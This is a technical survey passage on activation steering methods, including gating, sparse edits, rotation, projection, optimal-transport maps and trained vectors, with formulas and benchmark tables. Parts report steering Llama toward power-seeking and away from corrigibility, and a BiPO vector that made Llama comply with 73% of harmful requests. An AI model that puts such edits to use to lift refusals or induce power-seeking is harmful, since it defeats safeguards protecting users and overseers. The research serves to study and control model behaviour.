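Luo and colleagues compared several remedies on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The behaviour score in the table is the average rating, from 1 to 4, that a judge model gave for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Truthfulness is the score on open-ended TruthfulQA questions. Utility is the average score on tests of instruction following, science questions, common sense and GSM8K maths.

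| Method | Behaviour score | Truthfulness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| Plain query steering | 2.61 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| Conditional Activation Steering | 2.08 | 58.2 | 38.9 |
| SADI (selected entries) | 2.43 | 75.9 | 45.4 |
| Angular Steering | 2.12 | 56.9 | 49.7 |
| Key-orthogonal projection | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

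The plain methods need not reduce utility as much as they did in these tests, because Luo and colleagues applied the vectors at every layer and chose the strength that gave the strongest steering on each task, without regard to utility. A developer could keep more ability by accepting a weaker effect.

### Deciding when to steer

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), by Lee and colleagues, uses an ordinary steering vector and a second vector that represents the kind of input that should trigger steering, such as harmful requests. The method computes the cosine similarity between the model's current activation and the second vector, and adds the steering vector only if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

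The gate adds very little computation and one more stored vector. Its main requirements are a second set of contrasting examples, for the trigger, and a threshold that someone has to choose. A badly chosen threshold can make the gate miss prompts it should steer or open on prompts it should leave alone. In the table above, CAST lost about a third of the model's utility on tests unrelated to the steered behaviour. A closed gate changes nothing, so the gate must have opened on many of those questions.

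Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, or DSAS, replaces the on-off switch with a dial. For each layer, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train a small classifier that estimates how much an activation h resembles the unwanted text:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from logistic regression on unwanted sentences and neutral control sentences. The method then mixes the original activation with the steered one in proportion to g. For an added vector, this gives

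h′ = (1 − g)h + g(h + αv) = h + gαv

The gate multiplies the steering strength. In an example with two-entry activations, w is (2, −1), b is −1 and α is 2. A prompt that invites an insult has the activation (3, 1), a request for a recipe has (0.5, 2), and a question about the history of swearing has (1.5, 1.8).

| Prompt | w·h + b | Gate g | Strength with the dial | Strength with an on-off threshold of 0.5 |
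|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invites an insult | 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 2 |
| Asks for a recipe | 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Asks about swearing | 3 − 1.8 − 1 = 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 2 |

The dial, which scales steering strength with the score, still makes a small edit on the recipe prompt. The switch, which steers at full strength above a threshold and not at all below it, makes none. The borderline question scores barely over the threshold, so the switch applies full strength, while the dial applies about half.

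DSAS learns from the average activation of each sentence, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic. But it sets the steering strength separately for each token, so it can steer harder partway through an answer if the text turns toxic.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested it with 32 toxic, 32 harmless and 32 neutral control sentences. For each method, they report the lowest toxicity reached while perplexity on Wikipedia rose by no more than 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 3% of its original value. This is fairer than comparing the methods at full strength, because the same limits on damage apply to each.

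| Method | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| The same with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| The same with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

Adding DSAS to either steering method lowered toxicity on all three models. On Gemma, CAST left toxicity higher than plain Contrastive Activation Addition did, though it barely changed MMLU accuracy. Its gate probably stayed closed on much of the toxic text, the opposite of the failure in Luo and colleagues' tests.

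DSAS needs little extra data or computation. It uses the 32 extra neutral sentences and adds one vector and one constant per layer. On Gemma-2-2B, the gates at all 26 layers would take about 120,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 5 billion for the model itself. In the toxicity tests, DSAS needed no accuracy cut-off for its classifiers. In the banana experiment, the classifiers were much more accurate at some layers than others, and it steered only at layers where accuracy was above 75%.

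If a gate's classifier cannot separate unwanted from neutral activations, g stays near 0.5 everywhere and DSAS becomes ordinary steering at half strength. The classifiers also learn from unsteered activations, but in use they receive activations that earlier layers have already steered. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the gates and the edits together to remove this mismatch. The results were about as good overall, so the mismatch seems to matter little at these strengths.

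### Editing fewer numbers

A steering vector usually changes every entry of an activation, including many that have nothing to do with the behaviour. AUSteer, the method in Feng and colleagues' *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, edits only the entries that best distinguish positive texts from negative ones and adapts the strength to the input. The user must supply contrastive pairs and choose how many entries to edit, but the method needs no gradient training.

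Yang and colleagues used 10 entries and found almost no side effects, but the concept barely appeared either. AUSteer did no better than the random control at any available strength, up to 200. Feng and colleagues worked with reasoning and maths questions, where a small push towards the right answer may be enough. Making a model talk about an arbitrary topic probably takes a larger change.

Semantics-Adaptive Dynamic Intervention (SADI) is a less restrained method that finds the entries of the attention-head outputs that differ most between positive and negative examples. It then amplifies each in proportion to its current value, so the edit depends on the input. In tests by Luo and colleagues, SADI was nearly as truthful as Contrastive Activation Addition and kept more than twice the utility, but it still lost about a quarter of the unsteered model's score. It too requires choosing how many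 entries to edit.

Sparse edits can also target fewer attention heads or, as in LinEAS, fewer units. But choosing heads can only limit the damage so far, because the heads that contribute most to steering can also cause most of the harm. Luo and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly the steering vector would pull attention away from the focus set. Steering only the worst 20% raised truthfulness from 46.1 to 54.5 and cut average accuracy on common sense and maths from 72.9 to 43.8. Steering only the other 80% raised truthfulness to 58.2 and cut accuracy to 56.6.

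### Rotating instead of adding

Angular Steering, by Vu and Nguyen, keeps the length of the activation unchanged. It rotates the part of the activation that lies in a chosen plane containing the steering direction. Suppose that part is (3, 4), with the first entry along the steering direction. Adding a steering vector of (6, 0) gives (9, 4), which increases the length from 5 to 9.8. Rotating it by 53 degrees instead gives (5, 0), which points fully in the steering direction and still has length 5.

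The method needs no data beyond the usual contrasting examples, because the second axis of the plane comes from how the steering direction varies across layers. The developer stores two vectors instead of one and searches for an angle between 0 and 180 degrees instead of a strength. The version that Luo and colleagues tested turns an activation only if it already points partly in the target direction, so it also works as a simple gate.

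On Llama, rotation kept more utility than any other remedy except projection, but it steered weakly. On Gemma-9B, it raised truthfulness only from 67.5 to 68.1, while maths accuracy fell from 79% to 58%. The related method Spherical Steering also did poorly in SteerScope, where it raised the concept score on Gemma-2-2B by 0.08 points and lowered the fluency score by 0.23. If unusual activation length were the main cause of damage, rotation should have done better. An activation of normal length can still point in a direction that the later layers rarely or never received during training.

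### Avoiding directions that other tasks use

A steering vector does less harm if it avoids the directions on which other abilities rely. AlphaSteer applies this idea to refusals. It replaces the fixed vector with a matrix A, so that

h′ = h + αAh

and it chooses A so that Ah is close to zero for harmless requests. In the language of linear algebra, harmless activations lie in the null space of A. The matrix needs activations from text that should stay unchanged, and it has as many entries as the square of the activation's size. For Gemma-2-2B that is 5.3 million numbers per layer, the same as a conceptor. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues warn that so many parameters can overfit when data are scarce.

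Luo and colleagues first tried a similar method on queries. They removed the steering vector's components along the main directions in which keys differ, so that steering would leave attention unchanged. Removing directions that explained only 20% of the variation eliminated most of the steering effect, because query steering works by changing attention and the method blocked the wanted changes along with the unwanted ones.

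Their solution, called Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections or SKOP, blocks only the shift from focus tokens to the rest. It runs the model on ordinary tasks, takes the key of each focus token minus the key of each less important one, and finds the directions in which these differences are largest. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − UUᵀv

SKOP applies the correction to the riskiest 20% of heads and uses the original vector in the others. In the table above, it matched plain query steering almost exactly on behaviour and truthfulness. It lowered utility from 59.6 to 55.5, while plain query steering lowered it to 26.6. On Gemma-9B, utility fell from 57.0 to 50.0 with SKOP and to 24.8 with plain query steering.

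SKOP did more than weaken the vector. Luo and colleagues shrank the original vectors in the risky heads to the length SKOP would have given them. This gave about the same truthfulness as SKOP (64.5 against 64.1) but much lower average accuracy on common sense and maths (36.4 against 62.6). They also split the vectors in the risky heads into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and steered with each separately. The kept part produced 88% of the gain in truthfulness and 21% of the loss in accuracy. These results are good evidence that disturbed attention causes much of the damage in query steering.

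SKOP needs a calibration set. Luo and colleagues used 4,000 prompts from existing datasets. Calibration took less than five minutes on one GPU, needed no labels for the steered behaviour, and could be reused for every later steering task. Most of the protection remained with 1,000 prompts, and even 250 helped a great deal. The same values for SKOP's three settings worked for all tasks and both models. Luo and colleagues count one small matrix multiplication per selected head at inference, but v′ does not depend on the input, so a developer could compute it in advance and avoid that multiplication.

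### Checking the output before accepting it

The remedies so far use activations to assess an edit. An alternative is to check the edit's effect on the output and weaken the edit if that output is too unlikely. Plug and Play used an early version of this approach, blending the steered probabilities with those of the unmodified model.

Neural Procedural Memory, Zhao and colleagues' method for agents, chooses the steering strength once per task. It tries several strengths and uses the largest one that changes the next-token probabilities by no more than a set limit. This requires choosing a limit but no neutral examples. Testing the strengths took 130 of the 293 milliseconds before the first token, more than any other step.

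Checking at every token would take much more computation. It requires both the steered and the unsteered probabilities, which means two forward passes per token instead of the usual one, and each rejected strength adds another. The two passes can run in parallel on a GPU, but if the edit changes keys and values, each needs its own KV cache. This check would catch a sudden run of nonsense but could miss an answer that gradually drifts away from the request while each token remains plausible.

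### Do the remedies protect tasks they were not calibrated on?

The tests of DSAS give some evidence that a method can learn from one kind of neutral text and still protect other kinds. The control sentences came from a dataset of prompts for studying toxicity, while the utility tests used Wikipedia sentences and MMLU's exam questions. The toxic test prompts also came from a different dataset than the training sentences.

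GSM8K, a maths test, supplied both calibration prompts and test questions for SKOP, which could have made the results look too good. However, on Llama, scores fell less on the three tests that were absent from the calibration set. Maths accuracy fell by 8.6 points, compared with 5.3 for common sense and less than 1.5 for science questions and instruction following.

Luo and colleagues also calibrated SKOP on one kind of text at a time. Its average score on the four utility tests was 52.4 with general instructions, 51.1 with maths and 42.7 with reading comprehension, compared with 55.5 for the mixed set and 26.6 for plain query steering. The protection carries over to tasks unlike the calibration text, but it is weaker when the calibration set is narrow.

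In a harder test, Luo and colleagues steered Llama to put its answers in quotation marks while it searched for a fact hidden in a long text. At 16,000 tokens, the model found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 88.2% with SKOP and 72.6% with plain query steering. With SKOP, it also used quotation marks in 71.6% of answers, twice as often as with the plain vector. At 1,000 tokens, it found the fact almost equally often with either method, so a test on short prompts would have shown little benefit from SKOP.

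These tests were in English. SteerScope found that steering usually reduces relevance and fluency more in other languages, but it did not test DSAS or SKOP. A developer who serves users in Korean or Spanish would need to check whether a gate or projection calibrated on English text still limits the damage in those languages.

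## Can two unmatched collections of text replace matched pairs?

Two unmatched collections can replace matched pairs for a plain steering vector, because the difference between their mean activations doesn't depend on how the texts are paired. They can also support a finer edit that adjusts the spread of the activations as well as their average. Such edits have reduced toxic language using 32 sentences from each collection, but they have done badly at making a model mention a given topic.

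Unmatched collections take less work to prepare than matched pairs. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, a method for controlling style, object to the expense of parallel corpora, which contain the same content written in two styles. Unmatched collections still need labels, so a person or a classifier has to sort, for example, toxic comments from harmless ones. But nobody has to write a harmless version of each toxic comment or judge which of two answers is better.

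### Matching a distribution, one number at a time

Distribution matching uses a source set of text, which shows the unwanted behaviour, and a target set, which shows the wanted behaviour. The aim is to change the source activations so that they are distributed like the target activations.

Suppose one activation entry has the values 0, 1 and 2 on three toxic sentences, and 4, 6 and 8 on three harmless ones. The means are 1 and 6, so a steering vector adds 5 to the toxic values, giving 5, 6 and 7. Their mean now matches the harmless mean, but their range is only half as wide as the harmless range.

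To correct the spread too, sort both lists and match them by rank: 0 with 4, 1 with 6, and 2 with 8. The line

T(z) = 2z + 4

passes through all three points, so it turns the source values into exactly 4, 6 and 8. The sentences behind 0 and 4 need have nothing in common, because the sorting uses only the numbers. It also happens separately for each entry, so a toxic sentence may have one partner for the first entry and a different one for the second.

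With real data, no line fits every point, and the method takes the one with the smallest squared error. For sorted source values a_i and target values b_i, with means ā and b̄, that line is T(z) = ωz + β, where

ω = Σ (a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / Σ (a_i − ā)²  and  β = b̄ − ωā

In the example, ω = (2 + 0 + 2) / (1 + 0 + 1) = 2 and β = 6 − 2 × 1 = 4. If the two sets differ only by a shift, ω is 1 and the edit is an ordinary steering vector.

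Optimal transport, the theory behind this, studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. For single numbers and the usual measures of movement, keeping the values in order achieves that minimum, which is why sorting works.

How much better the line does than a vector depends on the data. In this example, most of the difference was in the mean, so adding 5 reduces the average squared gap between the sorted lists from 25.7 to 0.67. Applying the line instead reduces it to 0.

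Because the method treats each entry separately, it can miss differences in how entries combine. Suppose the source activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the target activations are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each entry takes the values 0 and 1 in both sets, so the method makes no correction, although the two sets have no activation in common. A map that handled all entries jointly could account for the difference, but it would need far more examples to estimate and more memory to store.

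### Linear AcT fits one layer after another

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues applied this line-fitting to language models in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2025) and called it Linear AcT. They average each sentence's activations over its tokens, fit one line per entry, and apply the lines while the model runs. The formula gives ω and β directly, so the method needs no gradient descent. It stores two numbers per edited entry, twice as many as a steering vector.

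The edited activation is a mixture of the old value and the new one:

T(z, λ) = (1 − λ)z + λT(z)

With λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and with λ = 1 the edit applies in full. At λ = 0.5, the value 1 in the example moves to 3.5 instead of 6. The strength λ therefore has a natural maximum, whereas a steering vector's α has none and usually has to be found by trying several values.

Many earlier methods fit the same formula with one of the two numbers fixed. Contrastive Activation Addition sets ω to 1 and β to the difference of means. AURA, which damps units that respond to toxic text, changes ω and leaves β at 0. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the spread of activations in Gemma-2-2B differs between toxic and harmless sentences, so a method that fixes ω at 1 leaves part of the difference between the two sets uncorrected.

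Multiplying can also do harm. The map in the example was fitted to source values between 0 and 2, but a harmless prompt might have the value 6. The map would send it to 16, far beyond any target value, while the steering vector would send it only to 11. When removing a behaviour, Linear AcT therefore edits only values within the range observed in the source set, which would leave the 6 unchanged. This restriction gives less protection in practice because the source and target ranges can overlap. When injecting a concept, Linear AcT edits every value.

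At its best setting, Linear AcT cut the share of toxic continuations by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma-2-2B and 4.3 on Llama-3-8B, with little change in perplexity or MMLU accuracy.

### Why separately fitted layers interfere

Each layer of a transformer takes the output of earlier layers as input, so an edit at layer 5 also changes the activations at layer 6. Suppose the gap between source and target is 5 at both layers in the unmodified model, and layer 6 passes on its input unchanged. If the edits are fitted separately, each adds 5. Applying both moves the activation at layer 6 by 10, which overshoots the target by 5.

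When Rodríguez and colleagues applied Contrastive Activation Addition to every layer, the model's general ability collapsed, possibly because each vector added the full gap to the same running sum.

Linear AcT avoids the simplest form of the problem by fitting the layers in order. It fits an edit for the first layer, runs the model again with that edit in place, fits the second layer's edit to the new activations, and continues through the last layer. In the example, the edit at layer 5 has already closed the gap, so layer 6 needs no edit. Fitting in order worked better than fitting all layers at once on the unmodified model.

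Editing the layers in order still has a weakness, because the method never revises earlier edits. It picks the best edit for layer 5 using layer 5 alone, even if a slightly different one would have left layers 6 to 26 much closer to the target. Errors that a linear edit cannot correct then pass to the next layer, which may amplify them.

### LinEAS trains all the edits together

LinEAS keeps the same kind of edit but chooses all of them jointly. For layer ℓ,

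T_ℓ(z) = ω_ℓ ⊙ z + b_ℓ

where ω_ℓ and b_ℓ hold one scale and one shift per entry, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Rodríguez and colleagues train the edits to reduce the sum of the mismatches at all edited layers:

C = Σ_ℓ Σ_j (1/n) Σ_i (s_ℓji − t_ℓji)²

s_ℓji is the i-th smallest value of entry j at layer ℓ across n source texts, measured with the edits switched on, and t_ℓji is the corresponding value for the target texts in the unmodified model. This sums the same squared gap between sorted lists as before, known as a squared Wasserstein distance, over entries and layers.

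Each training step runs the source texts through the edited model and uses backpropagation to compute how every scale and shift at every layer affects the total mismatch. The mismatch at layer 20 can therefore change the edit at layer 5. The model's own weights stay frozen. The target activations never change, so the program can compute them once and store them.

A second term keeps the edits few. The full loss is L = C + γR, with

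R = λ₁ Σ_ℓ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₁ + ‖b_ℓ‖₁) + λ_G Σ_ℓ √d_ℓ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₂ + ‖b_ℓ‖₂)

where d_ℓ is the number of entries at layer ℓ. A scale of 1 and a shift of 0 mean no edit, so R charges for every departure from them. The part with λ₁ adds up the absolute sizes of the changes and pushes individual entries back to no edit. The part with λ_G treats the scales of a layer as one group and the shifts as another, and can switch off a whole group. The number γ sets how much R counts.

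After each gradient step, the program moves every change towards zero by a small fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than that amount. With an amount of 0.1, a change of 0.30 becomes 0.20 and a change of 0.05 becomes zero. The program then shrinks each group in a similar way. Ordinary gradient descent would leave many tiny changes where this method leaves exact zeros.

The LinEAS loss has no term for the model's output, so it doesn't measure whether an answer is polite or fluent. LinEAS uses no more supervision than Linear AcT.

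### The toxicity test

Rodríguez and colleagues also ran the toxicity test described earlier for DeepSeek-7B on three other models. The 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences came from Jigsaw, a collection of labelled online comments, and the 1,000 prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts. The models also answered 2,546 prompts from TET, a set written to provoke toxic answers. LinEAS ran without the sparsity penalty in this test.

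The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B. ReFT, like LoReFT, trains low-rank edits to the activations by gradient descent.

| Method | Stored numbers | Toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic, TET | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 4.00% | 13.39% | 14.79 | 53.0% |
| Prompting | – | 4.60% | 12.32% | 14.81 | 53.2% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, middle layer | 2,300 | 4.93% | 14.04% | 14.88 | 51.5% |
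| Contrastive Activation Addition, all layers | 60,000 | 0.80% | 2.44% | 23.52 | 26.9% |
| ReFT | 540,000 | 2.85% | 11.15% | 19.93 | 49.0% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 60,000 | 1.17% | 7.15% | 14.00 | 52.8% |
| Linear AcT | 120,000 | 1.60% | 7.76% | 14.78 | 52.4% |
| LinEAS | 240,000 | 0.73% | 4.02% | 15.46 | 52.2% |
| LoRA with classifier reward | 800,000 | 0.83% | 3.47% | 15.38 | 52.6% |

LinEAS and the LoRA baseline were clearly the best methods, apart from Contrastive Activation Addition at all layers, which wrecked the model. However, LoRA was trained with a reward from the same classifier that scored the outputs. LinEAS did slightly more damage than Linear AcT, raising perplexity by 0.67 while Linear AcT left it unchanged. Linear AcT did no better than Inference-Time Intervention, even though it corrects the spread of the activations and Inference-Time Intervention only adds a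 vector. But Inference-Time Intervention ran at a strength chosen by a search, while Linear AcT ran at its default strength.

The TET figures are more reliable because the difference between Linear AcT and LinEAS is about 95 continuations in 2,546 on TET, compared with about 9 in 1,000 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Gemma was also the model where LinEAS did best. The next table gives toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts before the slash and on TET after it.

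| Model | Unmodified | Inference-Time Intervention | Linear AcT | LinEAS | LoRA with classifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00 / 23.09% | 1.87 / 18.16% | 1.50 / 13.88% | 1.07 / 12.70% | 1.07 / 7.94% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.00 / 13.39% | 1.17 / 7.15% | 1.60 / 7.76% | 0.73 / 4.02% | 0.83 / 3.47% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30 / 18.62% | 2.83 / 15.18% | 2.23 / 11.08% | 2.30 / 12.09% | 1.97 / 5.07% |
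| Qwen-7B | 3.92 / 25.16% | 2.97 / 20.68% | 2.25 / 16.04% | 1.88 / 15.39% | 1.30 / 6.59% |

On DeepSeek, Linear AcT left slightly less toxicity than LinEAS on both sets of prompts, though LinEAS kept slightly more of the model's general ability. On the two Qwen models, LinEAS led on TET by about one point or less, which is within the variation between runs. The LoRA baseline did best on TET every time, and on the 7-billion-parameter models it left less than half as much toxicity as LinEAS. Rodríguez and colleagues describe LinEAS as often on par with this baseline, which matches the results on the easier prompts but overstates how well LinEAS did on TET.

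These figures come from an early 2025 version of the paper, and one comparison may have changed since. A third-party summary of the version published at NeurIPS has the same Gemma figures for Linear AcT and LinEAS, but for Qwen-7B it lists TET toxicity of 21.64% for Linear AcT and 14.95% for LinEAS, which would be a much clearer lead for LinEAS.

### What the extra computation bought

With the same 64 sentences, preparation took 4 seconds for Inference-Time Intervention, 16 for Linear AcT, 564 for LinEAS and 5,940 for the LoRA baseline, which was trained with reinforcement learning. LinEAS got more out of the same labels than Linear AcT but took about 35 times as long, or about a tenth as long as the LoRA baseline.

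The extra computation clearly improved the result on Gemma but not on DeepSeek. Even on Gemma, the size of the benefit from joint training is uncertain, because the two methods also edited different places in the model. Rodríguez and colleagues chose the best place for each method, which was the output of each attention layer for Linear AcT and the outputs of normalisation steps for LinEAS. Gemma has two suitable normalisation steps per layer, so LinEAS stored twice as many numbers as Linear AcT on that model. They also varied the places and report that LinEAS depended on them much less than the other two methods did, which makes it more practical for anyone who doesn't want to search for the best place.

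Nine minutes is a short time to spend on an edit that a developer will keep for months. It is harder to justify if each user wants a new edit, or if training has to run on a phone, since backpropagation also needs more memory than Linear AcT's forward passes.

### Editing one unit in a hundred

The sparsity penalty can remove most of the edits without losing the effect. On Qwen-7B, Rodríguez and colleagues gradually raised γ from 0 to 0.1. With about 1% of units still edited (about 1,000 of the roughly 100,000 editable units at the chosen places), toxicity was about the same as with all of them edited, while perplexity and MMLU accuracy improved.

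After 100 steps of training, the edits had little effect on toxicity, and after 10,000 steps they had begun to damage the model, probably because they were overfitting the 32 sentences. The main results use 1,000 steps.

The penalty also shows where edits are most useful. On Gemma-2-2B, it kept edits in much the same layers for each of five everyday concepts. These edits were concentrated in layers 14 to 16 of the 26 when the penalty acted mainly on single units, and in a few earlier layers, such as 5, 8 and 9, when it acted mainly on whole layers. A developer using a simpler method could try those layers first, but would need a new search to find the best layers for another model.

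Even with sparsity, someone has to tune γ. If γ is too high, too few edits remain to reduce toxicity.

### Combining two concepts

To make two changes at once, a user can add two steering vectors, but two maps have to be applied one after the other, and their order matters. For example, if T₁(z) = 2z + 4 and T₂(z) = 0.5z + 1, applying T₁ first turns 1 into 6 and then 4, while applying T₂ first turns 1 into 1.5 and then 7.

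Each map is meant for unsteered activations, but the second map to run receives activations that the first has already changed. Rodríguez and colleagues tested how much this matters using the concepts day, night, elephant, football and fishing. Gemma-2-27B wrote 50 sentences for each concept and another 50 about general situations, and the general sentences served as the source set for all five maps. Gemma-2-2B then continued "Once upon a time" 200 times, and a Qwen model judged whether the concepts appeared.

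| Method | Concept present, one map | One of the two present, both maps | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear AcT | 82% | 17% | 1.3% |
| LinEAS | 73% | about 52% | 16% to 19% |
| Prompting | – | 39% | 17% |

The higher LinEAS figure in the last column was measured with both parts of the sparsity penalty. Fewer edits probably mean fewer collisions, though the gain from 16% to 19% is small.

Linear AcT was better at injecting a single concept, so LinEAS's extra training did not help there. When two maps were combined, Linear AcT almost stopped working, while LinEAS produced both concepts in nearly a fifth of the continuations. A one-line prompt naming both concepts did almost as well on this small model. These results measure only whether the concepts appear, not how well the stories read.

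### Results from later comparisons

Later results also show transport maps reducing toxicity. Wizwand's *Toxicity Mitigation on RealToxicityPrompts (RTP)*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists Linear AcT as a baseline for a 2026 method called CHaRS. In these results, Linear AcT lowered toxicity on Gemma-2-2B from 2.93% to 0.67%, and CHaRS lowered it to 0.53%. The page lists no measure of utility.

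Whether these maps beat a plain vector is less certain. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, including two LinEAS developers, compared methods under equal limits on damage. Contrastive Activation Addition left less toxicity than LinEAS on two of three models. The plain vector was competitive once its strength was tuned, so part of the gap in the original table came from running it at a default strength.

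The results for injecting concepts are worse. Jin and colleagues report how Linear AcT scored on AxBench, on its scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear AcT, all layers | 0.187 | 0.161 |
| Linear AcT, layer 20 | 0.144 | 0.270 |
| Difference of means, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

At the same layer, Linear AcT scored below a difference of means on both models, so correcting the spread did not help. Jin and colleagues also found that both methods collapsed at high strengths. They did not test LinEAS, so joint training might do better on this benchmark.

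One reason for the low scores may be that text about a single concept is a narrow target. Suppose an entry takes the values 0, 4 and 8 on general text, but 5, 6 and 7 on text about football. The fitted map is T(z) = 0.25z + 5, so two prompts that differed by 8 on that entry now differ by 2. The map makes the activations resemble those for football text, but it also removes most of the difference between one request and another. Harmless text in general is a much broader target, so a map towards it should shrink these differences less. This is a guess that fits the arithmetic, and it cannot be the whole explanation, because the difference of means shrinks nothing and also scores badly.

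Both maps also edit every input as if it came from the source set. A gate like the one in DSAS can weaken the edit on other text, but Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues advise adding a separate set of neutral texts when the target is narrow, such as a few refusal phrases. This third collection doesn't need matching either.

*SAKE* (2025) uses optimal transport to change a fact that a model has learned, rather than the tone or topic of its output. It treats the fact as a distribution of prompts, including paraphrases and logical implications, and shifts the model's behaviour on all of them. *SAKE* reports more robust edits than earlier methods.

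### Would matched texts have worked better?

None of these experiments tested a transport method on both matched and unmatched data, so the value of matching has to be judged from other evidence. Linear AcT and LinEAS could not use the pairing itself, because sorting, like averaging, discards the information about which texts were paired. Matched texts could still help by balancing unrelated features such as length. If the harmless comments were all short, the maps would learn to imitate both their typical length and how little it varies, whereas a steering vector would pick up only the average.

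For toxicity, 32 unmatched sentences on each side were enough for a large effect, and labelled collections already exist. For mentioning a topic, the best evidence favours matching. Ye and colleagues got better steering vectors from tightly matched contrasts than from ordinary negative examples on all three of their models. A developer who can easily build such pairs has little reason to use unmatched collections instead.

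## What does training on preferences or example answers add?

Training uses gradient descent to adjust a steering edit so that the wanted answers become more likely. A difference of means comes from recorded activations, so researchers can't tell whether it changes the output until the vector is finished. On AxBench, trained edits usually score about twice as high as a difference of means, or higher. They take more computation to prepare and need preference pairs or example answers, which the newest methods collect in advance for thousands of behaviours.

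### Why a vector read from activations can fail

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, traced some failures of Contrastive Activation Addition to its multiple-choice questions. In one question, someone has found buried gold and asks whether to (A) keep it secretly or (B) tell the authorities. The method treats the activation at the letter A as an example of wealth-seeking. But when Cao and colleagues placed "(A)" after the question and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue, with the wealth-seeking vector added at every step, the model replied that it could not recommend claiming the gold. The continuation also contradicted the supplied letter in nearly every training example meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

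Because the letter was part of the input, its activation shows that the model has read option A, not that the model is about to defend that option. Ye and colleagues found something similar in free text, where vectors taken from answers that already showed the behaviour were the least effective for steering.

Gradient descent avoids the problem by scoring the output. The simplest loss uses a prompt x and an example answer y that shows the behaviour:

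loss(v) = −Σ log p(y_i | x, y_<i, v)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the answer's next token when v is added to its activations. The program runs the model with the current v, uses backpropagation to find how each entry of v affects the loss, changes v slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. The model's weights stay fixed.

Training the vector uses backpropagation, which works back from the loss through every layer above the edit. Those layers must keep their intermediate results until it reaches them. For a vector v at layer 15 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, 17 of the 32 layers must do this. Each keeps very roughly 80,000 numbers per token, so a batch of eight 200-token answers would take about 4 GB on top of the 13.5 GB for the weights. Full fine-tuning needs far more memory because the usual optimiser also stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight, rather than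 only for the 4,096 entries of v.

Training also takes many passes over the data. Cao and colleagues went through several hundred pairs 20 times for each persona, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition takes one pass over its pairs. Once trained, a vector needs no more storage, or compute to apply, than any other steering vector.

### BiPO: training a vector on preference pairs

Bi-directional Preference Optimization, or BiPO, is the method that Cao and colleagues propose. Each preference pair has a question q, a full answer r_T that shows the target behaviour, and a full answer r_O that shows the opposite. The loss comes from Direct Preference Optimization, a method for fine-tuning weights. For either answer r, let

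Δ(r) = log π(r | q, with dv added) − log π(r | q)

be the change in its log-probability caused by steering, where d is either 1 or −1. BiPO then minimises

loss = −log σ( dβ [Δ(r_T) − Δ(r_O)] )

averaged over the pairs. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which Cao and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the vector may take the model from its original behaviour.

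With no edit, neither answer's log-probability changes, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose that adding v raises the log-probability of the target answer by 4 and lowers that of the opposite answer by 2. The difference between these changes is 6, which becomes 0.6 after scaling by 0.1. σ(0.6) is 0.65, and the loss falls to 0.44.

The program picks d at random for each batch. When d is −1, it subtracts v from the activations, and the loss falls only if the opposite answer gains on the target answer. If subtracting v lowers the target answer by 3 and raises the opposite one by 1, the difference is −4. Multiplying by d gives 4, and the loss is 0.51. Training therefore produces one vector that strengthens the behaviour when added and weakens it when subtracted. Training with d = 1 alone would not optimise the effect of subtracting v.

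The training sets had between 307 and 700 questions per behaviour. For compliance with harmful requests, the original Llama model supplied only the refusal in each pair, so Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on a few harmful examples and used it to write the compliant answers. Steering this behaviour left the original model's weights unchanged but relied on fine-tuning to produce the training data.

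GPT-4 rated answers for power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. BiPO covered a wider range than Contrastive Activation Addition on all four personas, and than a difference of means over full answers. The unsteered model complied with no harmful requests, and neither baseline changed that, but with the BiPO vector it complied with 73%. Subtracting the same vector cut the success rate of one kind of jailbreak from 16% to zero. Those attacks had been optimised against the unsteered model, so the result is only weak evidence that subtraction would stop an attacker who knows about the vector.

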